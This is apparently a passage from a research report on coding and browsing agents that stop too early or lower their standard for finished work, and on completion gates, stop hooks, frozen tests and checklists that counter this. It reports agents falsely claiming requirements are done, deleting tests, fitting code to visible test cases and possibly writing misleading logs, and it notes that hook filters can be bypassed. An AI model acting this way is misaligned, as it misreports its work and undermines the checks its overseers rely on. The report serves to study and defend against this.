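The same agent was much more careful when asked to find a camping product that weighed 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened matched, but it still opened the other two, rejected both for being too heavy, and went back to add the first. These runs show that the agent's care could vary between similar tasks, but not how often it was careful, because the researchers chose the runs as illustrations. If both products had been on one long shopping list, with the camping product first and the dress last, the log would have looked like drift, although ordinary variation could have produced it.

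Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs on the same task and found the last state the two runs shared. In some pairs, the failed run took the final action at that point while the successful run kept looking. Most of the actions the failed runs skipped were opening items and moving between pages. In other pairs, the successful run finished and the failed one carried on. Of the extra actions OpenAI's agent took in those failed runs, 64% opened more items and 32% were further searches.

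*WebArena-Pro* (2026) describes similar shortcuts, in which agents answered from a title or nearby text without inspecting the video, song, image or document itself. It also warns that a short run alone doesn't show that an agent stopped too early, since the agent may have succeeded quickly.

Some early stops are correct. In a task from Chung and colleagues, a small agent called Fara had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool. It found the right one and stopped at the payment page, because its developers had trained it to stop before entering personal and payment details. The usual scoring counts this as a failure.

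### Stopping on the first page of results

A stopping rule can work well on one website and badly on another. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on two versions of the same imitation marketplaces. One was neutral, and the other used common sales tactics such as sponsored placement and costs that appear late. Both versions had the same products and prices, and each task had exactly one best product.

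The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of its runs on the neutral version. In all 50 of its runs on the other version, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's firm requirements but wasn't the best.

The agent may have followed the same rule in both versions, such as comparing a few acceptable products and buying the best of them. That rule is reasonable if the first results are a fair sample, but it fails if the marketplace lists the best product far down the results. The drop from 90% to zero could therefore have happened without any change in the agent's standard.

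The researchers also use the term "objective drift" for another error. When a user asked for a laptop with low weight and long battery life, the agent tended to favour whichever preference came first in the request. In 86 of 100 runs, it bought the product that was best on the first-named preference among those it had inspected. The experiment didn't test whether this priority, which came from the wording of the request, changed during the run.

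One harness required the agent to identify the user's objective before browsing and to verify its choice before buying. It raised Sol's success rate on the hardest tasks from zero to 80%. With the same harness, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% on an easier set, so the procedure depends on a model that can carry it out.

### Long searches and late confidence

In research tasks, the longest searches are often the ones that fail. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the relevant ones. The agents found most of their useful evidence early. In correct runs they stopped soon afterwards, while in wrong runs they searched far longer and found little or nothing new. The most accurate model,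 GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

A constant standard would produce this pattern, because an agent that answers once the evidence clearly supports one candidate will finish quickly if it finds that evidence and keep searching if it doesn't. The extra searches in wrong runs differ from the late stops in the coding replays, where the agent already had a correct patch.

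Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes an agent would give the same answer if the limit cut its search short.

A harness could save more if it could predict early which runs would fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether uncertainty signals make this possible. They ran five open models eight times on each of 646 questions from three benchmarks. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and they calculated several other measures from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

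They scored each signal by its AUROC. For stated confidence, this is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. At the end of the run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help.

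The researchers attribute this mainly to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. They detected it in 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later drops poorly predicts whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

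Confidence during the run was more useful on command-line tasks, where GLM-4.7 scored 0.66 to 0.72 at intermediate points, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the research questions. Commands can change files permanently, which makes it harder to start again in another direction, and agents switched course less often on these tasks.

An agent's final confidence can help a harness decide whether to accept its answer. If the harness rejected every answer with a confidence below 80, 95% of the rejected answers would be wrong, but it would catch only 46% of the failures. With a cutoff of 90, 88% of the rejected answers would be wrong, and it would catch 76% of the failures. For a similar number of steps, restarting the runs that ended with low confidence produced more correct answers than interrupting agents partway through to have them reconsider.

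The same data contain a possible sign of drift. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through the runs to 65% at the end. An agent that stopped as soon as its confidence passed a fixed level would be more confident at the end than halfway through. But the earlier figure probably reflects confidence in a promising line of search rather than in a finished answer, and some runs reached the limit of 80 tool calls. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the agents had lowered their standard for an answer.

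### Automatic judges of browsing runs

When a browsing task has no test suite, researchers often use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. If the judge accepts unfinished tasks as complete, the results count premature stops as successes.

One widely used automatic judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark, assesses runs from the screenshots and the agent's final answer. Another, WebJudge, identifies the main requirements of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and ignores the final answer, because the agent may have invented it. In its original evaluation, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs. But on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 runs with expert labels, no automatic judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures.

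*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares both judges with its own Universal Verifier, which writes separate criteria for each task and looks for screenshots relevant to each criterion. The table compares the verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B. The false pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepted, and the false fail rate is the share of successful runs that it rejected.

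| Judge and model | Agreement, 140 runs | False passes | False fails | Agreement, 106 runs | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% | 48% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 10% | 44% | 74% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 22% | 33% | 64% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 7% | 57% | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1% | 32% | 88% | 8% | 31% |

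Newer models made the older judges accept fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes but still rejected almost a third of successful runs. The second set is the fairer test because the researchers used the first to develop the verifier.

Human labels are uncertain too. After annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, and their chance-corrected agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The reasoning may have helped them notice real failures they had missed, or it may have misled some of them.

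The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results. On the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs and 90.6% of GPT-5's, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's and 71.0% of GPT-5's.

Later judges still make frequent errors when they have only a recording. Sun and colleagues tested four judges on recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The judges agreed with the reference labels on 75.4% to 82.7% of the runs. The researchers' own judge, VeriCUA, did best, but in 23% of the runs the recording didn't show whether the task was complete, so VeriCUA fell back on its initial judgment. On phones and desktops, where it could inspect files and databases after the run, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports.

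Judges do better with a reference answer or a record of what happened on the server. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge that saw the correct answers agreed with people on 48 of 50 cases and passed one wrong answer. Pham-Dinh and colleagues gave their judge the website's request log, and a human audit of 120 runs found it 92.2% accurate. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports agreement of 88% to 97% on three measures for web agents, each based on 100 cases split evenly between the judge's passes and fails. The even split makes these figures hard to compare with those from ordinary sets of runs.

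### Why drift is harder to study on the web

Much less is known about criterion drift in browsing agents than in coding agents, where the evidence is already thin. Researchers studying coding agents can save a patch after every step, restore a paused run and count the tests an agent runs over several hours. None of these browsing studies measured whether an agent would accept the same work with the same evidence at two points in a run.

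Live websites make such a test difficult. Prices and search results change, so an experimenter can't reliably restore an earlier state, and a real purchase may be impossible to undo. A search also produces nothing like a code patch that someone could score at each step.

The imitation websites that Chung and colleagues built would avoid most of these problems. An experimenter could give an agent a list of 30 products to buy, each with a requirement that the agent can check only on the product's own page. The products would be in random order so that later ones were no harder on average. The websites would record whether the agent viewed the relevant detail before adding each product to the cart. If it checked nearly all of the first ten and few of the last ten, its standard would probably have drifted. The list would need decoys throughout that fail their requirements, because an agent that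 never found a mismatch might reasonably stop checking.

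## Trials of acceptance tests and completion gates

A company that doesn't want to rely on an agent's own standard can write the standard as a program. An acceptance test is a check, written before the work starts, that the finished work must pass. A completion gate can run this test each time the agent tries to stop. The agent's idea of "finished" may still drift, but the drift no longer determines when the run ends, as long as the agent can't change the test.

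### Pinning down the 40 endpoints

The existing tests pass before the endpoint migration begins, so the company needs conditions that fail at the start and pass only when the work is complete.

It could begin by exporting the list of 40 endpoints from the old service and recording its responses to several requests for each one. The gate would then start the service with the old framework switched off, send the same requests and compare the responses. The old framework has to be off because otherwise an endpoint that nobody had migrated would still respond correctly. The gate would also run the existing tests and compare their number with the original count, in case the agent deletes one, as the agent in Zhang's example did.

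The company should run the gate once before the agent starts. The gate should report that none of the 40 endpoints has been migrated and that all the existing tests pass. If an endpoint already counts as migrated, its check is too weak. For example, a check that only requires a "not found" reply will pass on an endpoint that doesn't exist yet. The company could also migrate one endpoint by hand to confirm that the gate accepts correct work.

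The list, the recorded answers and the script must be somewhere the agent can't write to. A read-only folder may be enough, but a separate machine that copies the agent's code and tests it is safer. The agent must also be unable to change the setting that makes the harness run the gate.

When the agent tries to stop, the harness runs every check on a clean copy of the code and returns the failures. A message such as "31 of 40 endpoints pass; 32 to 40 still need the old framework" is more useful than a refusal with no explanation.

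The agent also needs a way to end the run honestly if the condition is impossible to meet. The harness should then record the task as incomplete, with the agent's explanation. Without a simple way to hand the task back, agents in ImpasseBench often used up their whole budget. If the company retires nine endpoints during the migration, a person should shorten the list, because an agent that could shorten it could also weaken its own standard.

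### Stop hooks

Some coding tools already let users attach a completion gate. In Claude Code, a hook is a command or other check that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent loop. According to Anthropic's reference, a Stop hook runs when the main agent finishes responding. If the hook's script exits with code 2, or returns a decision to block with a reason, the harness passes the script's message to the model and the run continues. The code change *Stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* adds a similar hook to Codex.

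If the script is deterministic, it returns the same result for the same code at step 50 and step 500, whatever the conversation contains. Anthropic also offers hooks in which a model judges the condition, but these are only as reliable as the model's ability to verify work.

A condition that the agent can't meet could keep it running forever. Claude Code therefore tells the script whether the agent is already continuing because of a Stop hook, and it overrides the hook after eight continuations in a row. The count resets each time the model calls a tool, so the cap stops an agent that only repeats that it has finished, but not one that runs a useless command between attempts to stop. The user needs a separate limit on turns or spending to stop the second kind. A run that reaches the cap ends with its condition unmet, so the end of a run doesn't prove that the tests passed.

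The hook also receives a list of background tasks that are still running, so the script can tell a finished run from one that is waiting for a job. Such a script could have saved the forecasting job in Fei and colleagues' example.

Another hook runs whenever an agent marks an item on its task list as complete, and can block the change. In the migration, endpoint 36 would then have to pass the same kind of check as endpoint 5. This protects against drift more directly than a single gate at the end, which can't prevent an agent from accepting weaker work along the way and having to redo it later.

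Other hooks can protect the gate by denying edits to the test files or blocking changes to the settings during a session. Administrators can install hooks that a user's settings can't disable. Anthropic warns that the filter for matching commands to hooks is only "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm prohibitions. An agent with a command line can change a file in many ways, and a hook that checks for one may miss the others.

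### Gates and progress tracking in PushBench

A gate can keep an agent working, but it can't make the agent's next step useful. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Push Your Agent*, using the benchmark PushBench. The agent has to find or process a set number of items, such as 50 files in a code repository that match a description. Each item is fairly easy, so that failures mostly come from the agent losing track or stopping too soon.

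They count only verified progress. Let D be the set of distinct items the agent has submitted so far, and let V(x) be 1 if an external verifier accepts item x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

valid count = |{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}|

The task is complete when the valid count is at least N, the number requested. If an agent is asked for 50 items and submits 60, of which 15 are repeats and another five are wrong, its valid count is 40 and the task is incomplete.

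The researchers compared three controllers, the part of the harness that carries out the model's chosen actions:

- The standard controller carries out every valid action, including a decision to stop.
- The gated controller also refuses to end the run, or to hand control back to the user, until the valid count reaches the target.
- The state-tracking controller adds a record of what the agent has searched and submitted. It removes repeated submissions and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page.

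The first experiment used 36 retrieval tasks from three Python projects, with targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items and limits of 30 to 180 steps. The researchers ran three OpenAI models in two simple harnesses, their own and one built with the toolkit LangGraph. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent reached the target.

| Model and harness | Standard | Gated | State-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
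| GPT-4.1 mini, own harness | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 8.3% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1, own harness | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 30.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4, own harness | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

Across all six rows, agents reached the target in 20% of runs with the standard controller, 25% with the gate and 73% with state tracking. For GPT-4.1 in LangGraph, the gate raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points, which was within the margin of error (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 22.2), while state tracking raised it by 41.7 points.

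The gate made little difference because many agents wasted their steps. Nearly 90% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were repeats, with or without the gate. Many agents reached a target of 10 under both the standard and gated controllers, but success often fell to zero at targets of 50 or 100.

The difference was starker in a second experiment, where each item was a small job, such as checking a count in a data file or correcting a record, and counted only after a checking program accepted the result. With the standard controller, agents completed none of 144 tasks. They stopped early in 27 runs and ran out of steps in the other 117. With the gate, they again completed none, and all 144 runs ran out of steps. With a controller that tracked pending and finished jobs, they completed 50 of 144, and the completion rate ranged from 25% to 50% depending on the model.

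The gate therefore made every run that would have stopped early use up its budget without finishing the task. This may still help the user, because a run that hits its limit is visibly unfinished.

However, the zeros probably reflect the simple harnesses more than a general failure to persist. GPT-5.4 got no jobs accepted in 96 standard and gated runs, yet it reached the target in 45.8% of runs in Letta, a harness with its own memory system. In another test, on small code repairs, agents in the simple harnesses again completed nothing without job tracking and 37.5% to 41.7% of tasks with it. Aider, an open-source coding tool, completed 91.7% with or without it. Good harnesses may already prevent many of the loops that the tracking controller corrected.

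The state-tracking controller also did some of the agent's work. Cai and colleagues removed its parts one at a time for GPT-4.1 in LangGraph. Filtering out repeated submissions did no better than the gate alone, but remembering which pages the agent had searched raised success to 44.4%. The full controller reached 72.2% because it also kept a buffer of items the agent had seen and could turn them into submissions. The gate alone used the same stopping condition, so much of the gain on retrieval came from better searching and submitting.

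The researchers then tried two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the largest retrieval tasks. They instructed the agents to continue until the verifier's count reached the target, and gave them a tool to look up that count. Each agent reached the target on seven of the nine 50-item tasks and three of the nine 100-item tasks. A longer prompt with instructions to track accepted, rejected and remaining items produced no additional successes.

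All four conditions showed the same drop, but they used the same 18 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Within any one condition, a fall from seven successes to three could easily be chance. Both agents have also had newer models since then. Still, the result suggests that telling an agent the completion condition and letting it check its progress isn't always enough for it to reach a large target.

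### Evidence for each part of an answer

Some tasks end with an answer and leave nothing to count or run. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a gate for these, called Evidence-Carrying Termination. The agent may finish only if it submits a certificate that links each part of its answer to evidence from the run. A program compares the certificate with two other records:

- The contract lists the parts that the answer must contain, the calculations allowed, and the subjects and dates that the evidence must cover. The agent doesn't write it.
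- The ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, which records the source, whether the call succeeded and what it covered.

Suppose the task is to report how a shop's sales changed between March and April. The agent's certificate gives the answer as −120, cites receipts 7 and 9, and names the calculation as a difference. The program checks the certificate without using a language model. It first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger and has every required part. It then checks that both receipts exist, that both calls succeeded, and that they cover the right shop and months. Finally, it confirms that the contract allows this calculation, subtracts 1,000 from 880, and compares the result with the agent's answer. If any check fails, the run continues and the agent receives a code for the reason.

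Liu first tested the gate on 288 frozen states with deliberate faults, such as a missing part, an altered figure or evidence from the wrong date. The gate accepted none of them, while the critic from an existing agent system accepted 252. This comparison favours the gate because the faults were designed around the requirements it checks.

A second test let the agents continue, with up to four decisions and three more tool calls per run. It used 22 tasks and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the runs started with all the necessary evidence, and the other half with a gap or error that the agent could still fix.

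| What decided whether the agent could stop | Stopped without support (66 incomplete starts) | Finished with support (all 132 runs) | Failed to finish (66 complete starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing system's controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| A model that read the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The gate reduced premature stops from 40 to zero without rejecting any run that was complete at the start. That drop is far too large to be chance, but the increase in supported answers from 92 to 97 is small and uncertain.

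As in PushBench, the gate appears to have mostly replaced false endings with unfinished runs, not with good answers. From the 66 incomplete starts, agents with the gate finished 31 with proper support and left 35 unfinished. With the existing controller, they finished 26 with proper support and stopped without it in the other 40. The gate helps someone who would have acted on those 40 answers, but that person still lacks most of the answers.

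Compared with the existing controller, the gate added an average of 0.9 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a US cent per run. That nearly doubled the number of turns, but the tasks were so small that the absolute overhead was trivial. The overhead would matter more for a gate that had to start a service and test 40 endpoints at each attempt.

The gate establishes only that the answer follows from the recorded evidence under the contract's rules, so its guarantee depends on the contract and the ledger being right. If the person who wrote the contract forgot to include refunds, an answer that ignores refunds will pass. If the software that writes the ledger records a failed query as successful, the gate will accept that too. The records carry hashes, short codes calculated from their contents, which show whether a receipt has changed since the agent's certificate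 cited it, but not whether it was true originally.

In the migration, an agent could write a log that shows all 40 endpoints passing even if some fail. A gate that only checked the log would let the agent stop, so the gate should run the tests itself.

Liu's tasks were also synthetic lookups and calculations. The contract for "how did sales change?" is short and fairly easy to get right, while a contract for a large piece of software may take days to write and still miss something.

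### Tests written by another agent

Many coding tasks come without acceptance tests, and writing them takes time. If the agent writes its own, it can make the same mistake in the test and the code. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the tests from writing the code.

One agent reads the bug report and the unfixed code and writes a test. The harness runs the test on the unfixed code, where it must fail, since a test that already passes can't detect the bug. The test agent gets up to five attempts. The harness then freezes the test, and a second agent, which can't edit the test, tries to repair the code. If the repair fails the test, the harness returns the output and the agent may revise its work up to five times. A pass ends the run, so the agent can't keep working after it has passed. The repair agent may submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong.

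In one task from Django, a web framework, the first repair checked the type of an argument only if the argument wasn't empty. The frozen test used an empty list, so it failed. The repair agent then changed the condition, passed the test and submitted the patch.

The table shows how the source of the tests affected the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two repair agents resolved. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B, and the researchers had trained one of them to repair code and respond to test results. A test counts as valid if it fails on the unfixed code and passes on the benchmark's reference fix.

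| Source of the frozen tests | Valid tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with weak tests than with no tests. The tests were frozen, so they couldn't drift, but many were wrong, and the agents presumably made some repairs worse to pass them. Freezing a standard prevents criterion drift, but it helps only if the standard is good enough. Otherwise, the harness holds the agent to a criterion that doesn't match the task.

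Requiring a test to fail on the unfixed code removes some useless tests, but a test that checks for the wrong behaviour will also fail on that code. The researchers could detect such tests because they had a reference fix, which a company still trying to fix a bug doesn't have.

The trained pair scored 72.6%, 11.4 points above the untrained agent working without tests. Better first repairs accounted for 7.1 points of that gain, and the frozen tests added the other 4.3. The comparison doesn't control for compute, and an agent with the same extra time but no separate tests might also have improved.

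The benefit nearly disappeared on harder tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, frozen tests raised the share of resolved tasks from 81.5% to 85.7% on Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on Pro. The benchmark's own tests would have raised the Pro figure to 73.4%, so good feedback could still have helped. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little of the required behaviour. A typical Pro task has three hidden tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, while a typical Verified task has one. Other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the result.

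### When the tests pass but the work isn't finished

The main objection to a fixed gate is that it may leave out part of what the user wants. METR (2025) measured this gap with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

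All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make the four mergeable, about a third of the time the issues had originally taken.

Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, the estimates didn't come from the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have high standards for documentation and style. The comparison is still useful because it shows what the tests left out. A company could add some of these missing checks to a gate, since programs can check formatting, types and test coverage, but programs are much worse at judging whether documentation is clear. A gate prevents drift only in the conditions it checks, so an agent's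 documentation could get worse between endpoints 5 and 36 while every test continued to pass.

Current models often do much of a task without completing it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) put agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 development assignments. The agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words, while the important requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven and GPT-6 Astra completed eight.

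A completion gate based only on the opening briefing would therefore miss much of the task. When Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments, so missing requirements weren't the only problem.

Part of the explanation is that an assignment counts only if every requirement passes. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would complete the whole assignment only 11% of the time. The agents also stopped too soon on individual requirements, since 31% of those they reported as complete failed their tests. A gate with a test for each requirement would catch these errors before handover, although PushBench suggests that agents wouldn't necessarily fix them all.

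Strict scoring doesn't always produce low results. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) applied a similar all-or-nothing rule to 56 simulated office workdays, each with a cross-department project and routine duties. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without a prohibited action, while 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. Because office work differs from software development, this result doesn't predict how Fable 5.2 would do in SWE-CoWork.

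An agent can also work to pass a fixed test instead of finishing the task. If the gate keeps returning the same failed request for customer 17's invoice, the agent could make the endpoint return that one invoice correctly and leave the rest broken. *AgentSWE* (2026) found a related problem when coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The coding agents fitted their work to the cases they could see and did badly on unseen ones. When the task was to improve an existing agent, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average.

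The company can reduce this risk by keeping some requests hidden. During the run, the gate could return full details of failures on the visible requests, but only the names of endpoints that fail the hidden ones. The agent would still learn something about the hidden requests from repeated attempts, so the company should save a few of them for a single check at the end.

A trial can test a completion gate on deliberately bad work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes this for a benchmark of 100 engineering tasks. Before release, each task's grading program had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change with no effect. Nearly half of the tasks also came with trial patches, including alternative solutions, lazy solutions and attempts to fool the grader, and the grader had to classify each correctly. Some criteria represented faults that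 would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code, however good the rest of it was.

For the migration, the gate should accept a correct endpoint written in an unusual way, and reject one that returns a stored answer or passes every request to a copy of the old service running elsewhere. Preparing these examples might take a programmer a day, which would be excessive for a small bug fix but reasonable for 40 endpoints that customers use.

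## Checklists, feature lists and agreed definitions of done

A completion gate can send requests to all 40 endpoints, but it can't easily check whether the migration guide explains a changed error message or whether the agent's notice to the teams that use the service is clear. A checklist can include these requirements alongside the testable ones. It breaks the task into separate conditions and records which ones the work has met.

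Keeping a checklist in a file outside the context prevents compaction from shortening "all 40 endpoints" to "the endpoints", as long as the agent rereads the file before it stops. The checklist also replaces one large judgement, such as whether a migration is finished, with many smaller ones.

A list fixes only the wording of each condition, so the agent can still start ticking items on weaker evidence. That is much harder with an item such as "endpoint 36 returns the recorded answer with the old framework switched off" than with "endpoint 36 works".

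### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents working on projects too large for one context window, in sessions that each started with no memory of the previous one. Late in a project, the agent in a new session would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the whole job done.

This may be criterion mismatch rather than criterion drift. The new session had to infer what "finished" meant from a short request and a partly working program. Its standard may have been too low throughout the session, even though the standard applied to the project had fallen between sessions.

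Anthropic responded by making the first session an "initializer agent", which wrote a file of requirements before any coding began. For a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, the file listed over 200 features, such as a user opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a response. Each entry had a description, steps for checking the feature and a field called "passes", which started as false. A later session could then use the file to see how much was missing, without relying on its impression of the program.

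According to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), which covers a talk by two Anthropic employees, the agent began each later session by reading a progress log, starting the program and confirming that the basics worked. It then chose a single failing feature, built it and tried it in a browser. If the feature worked, the agent saved the code and marked the feature as passing. Another session followed if any features were still failing.

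The coding agent was supposed to tick items without rewriting them, and according to Seven Mental's Chinese-language notes, it was allowed to change only the "passes" field. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than ordinary text. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* also recommends telling the model that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Neither the format nor the instructions prevent an agent from making forbidden edits. A harness could enforce the rule by comparing the file with the original after each session and rejecting any change outside the "passes" field.

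Anthropic used the feature list together with the progress log, the browser tests and the rule of one feature at a time. Its case report makes it plausible that a list keeps agents from stopping early, but there was no controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the list.

### Agreeing on "done" before each block of work

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a definition of done with two levels. A planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A request for a retro game maker, for example, became 16 features spread over ten sprints, or blocks of work. The planner described what the product should do but mostly left the technical design open, because an early technical mistake could affect everything built on it.

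Before each sprint, the agent that wrote the code, called the generator, negotiated a contract with a separate evaluator. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator could object that the scope was too large, a test was weak or a case was missing. They exchanged files until they agreed, and the generator started coding only after that. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the game maker's level editor alone.

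In the endpoint migration, the generator might propose that five endpoints return the right answer to a normal request, and the evaluator might add a request with an expired login. If they agree on the criteria first, the agent can't choose them to suit code it has already written. The agreement also leaves a dated record, so anyone can later compare the work the agent accepted with the agreed standard.

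Anthropic compared the full harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's game maker looked finished, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, and only the full harness had a planner, an evaluator and far more computation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of contracts in particular.

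Without the planner, the generator "under-scoped". It started building straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. But having fewer features doesn't always mean the agent stopped too early. Anthropic had told the planner to be ambitious, and it added sound effects and an AI tool for drawing characters, neither of which the request had mentioned. A planner can therefore cause a mismatch too, by making the agent keep working on things the user doesn't want.

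When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the sprints and the contract before each one, but kept the planner and an evaluation at the end. The new model no longer needed the work cut into pieces, and it worked coherently for over two hours on a music studio that runs in a browser. But the first evaluation found that several core features in the specification were display-only. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, for example. The second found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything. Contracts might have exposed these gaps earlier, or the generator might have made the same mistakes with them.

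Procedures like these can become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is a good reason to retest a checklist when the model changes, although a general system prompt is different from a checklist for a particular task.

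### Controlled tests

Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 code repositories and 57 publications about coding harnesses for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*. One comparison tested eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, with success rates from 68% to 88%. He called it "about the only thing anyone has properly measured". That is too harsh, but controlled tests of checklists on agents are scarce, and most change something besides the checklist.

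*Rules to Tools* (2026) tested whether rules work better when a program can check them. Two groups of agents had to repair failed solutions to scientific programming problems. Both had the same detailed written rules, and one also had the checking program. The table shows successful repairs out of two attempts per task.

| Task | Written rules | Written rules and checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
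| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 22 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

The checker raised the total from three successes in ten to seven, a gain of 40 percentage points with an interval of 10 to 70. A sign test, which counts only how many tasks each group did better on, gave p = 0.25. The groups' results differed on only three tasks, so this was the lowest value the test could have given.

Half of the extra successes came from task 22. The four checks supplied for that task found no violation in the code before or after the repair, so it is unclear how the checker could have helped. The experiment is encouraging, but it does not establish that an executable item works better than the same item written in words.

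A small test in *PolicyGuard* (2026) found almost no effect from adding a checklist. An airline customer-service agent worked with a verifier model on 26 tasks, twice each. The pair passed nine tasks with no checklist, nine with a checklist written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The one-task difference is well within chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

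*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a larger null result on a related question. Context files hold standing information about a project, such as its structure and conventions. In 288 runs by two agents on 17 real tasks, different ways of supplying these files made no measurable difference to correctness. Any effect was probably smaller than about 10 to 15 points, though the paper estimates that establishing equivalence within 10 points would require around 120 tasks. The agents mostly failed because they couldn't write the required code, and the files didn't change that. A checklist that reminds an agent to migrate endpoint 36 probably won't help either if the agent can't do the migration.

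A harness can keep track of work through planning, which Wang (2026) switched on and off in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, a comparison of 176 matched settings across four models. Planning made weaker models more accurate. For stronger models it mainly saved money and barely changed accuracy. It also changed where runs stopped, so it is relevant to the stopping criterion, though a plan does not always list the conditions for finishing.

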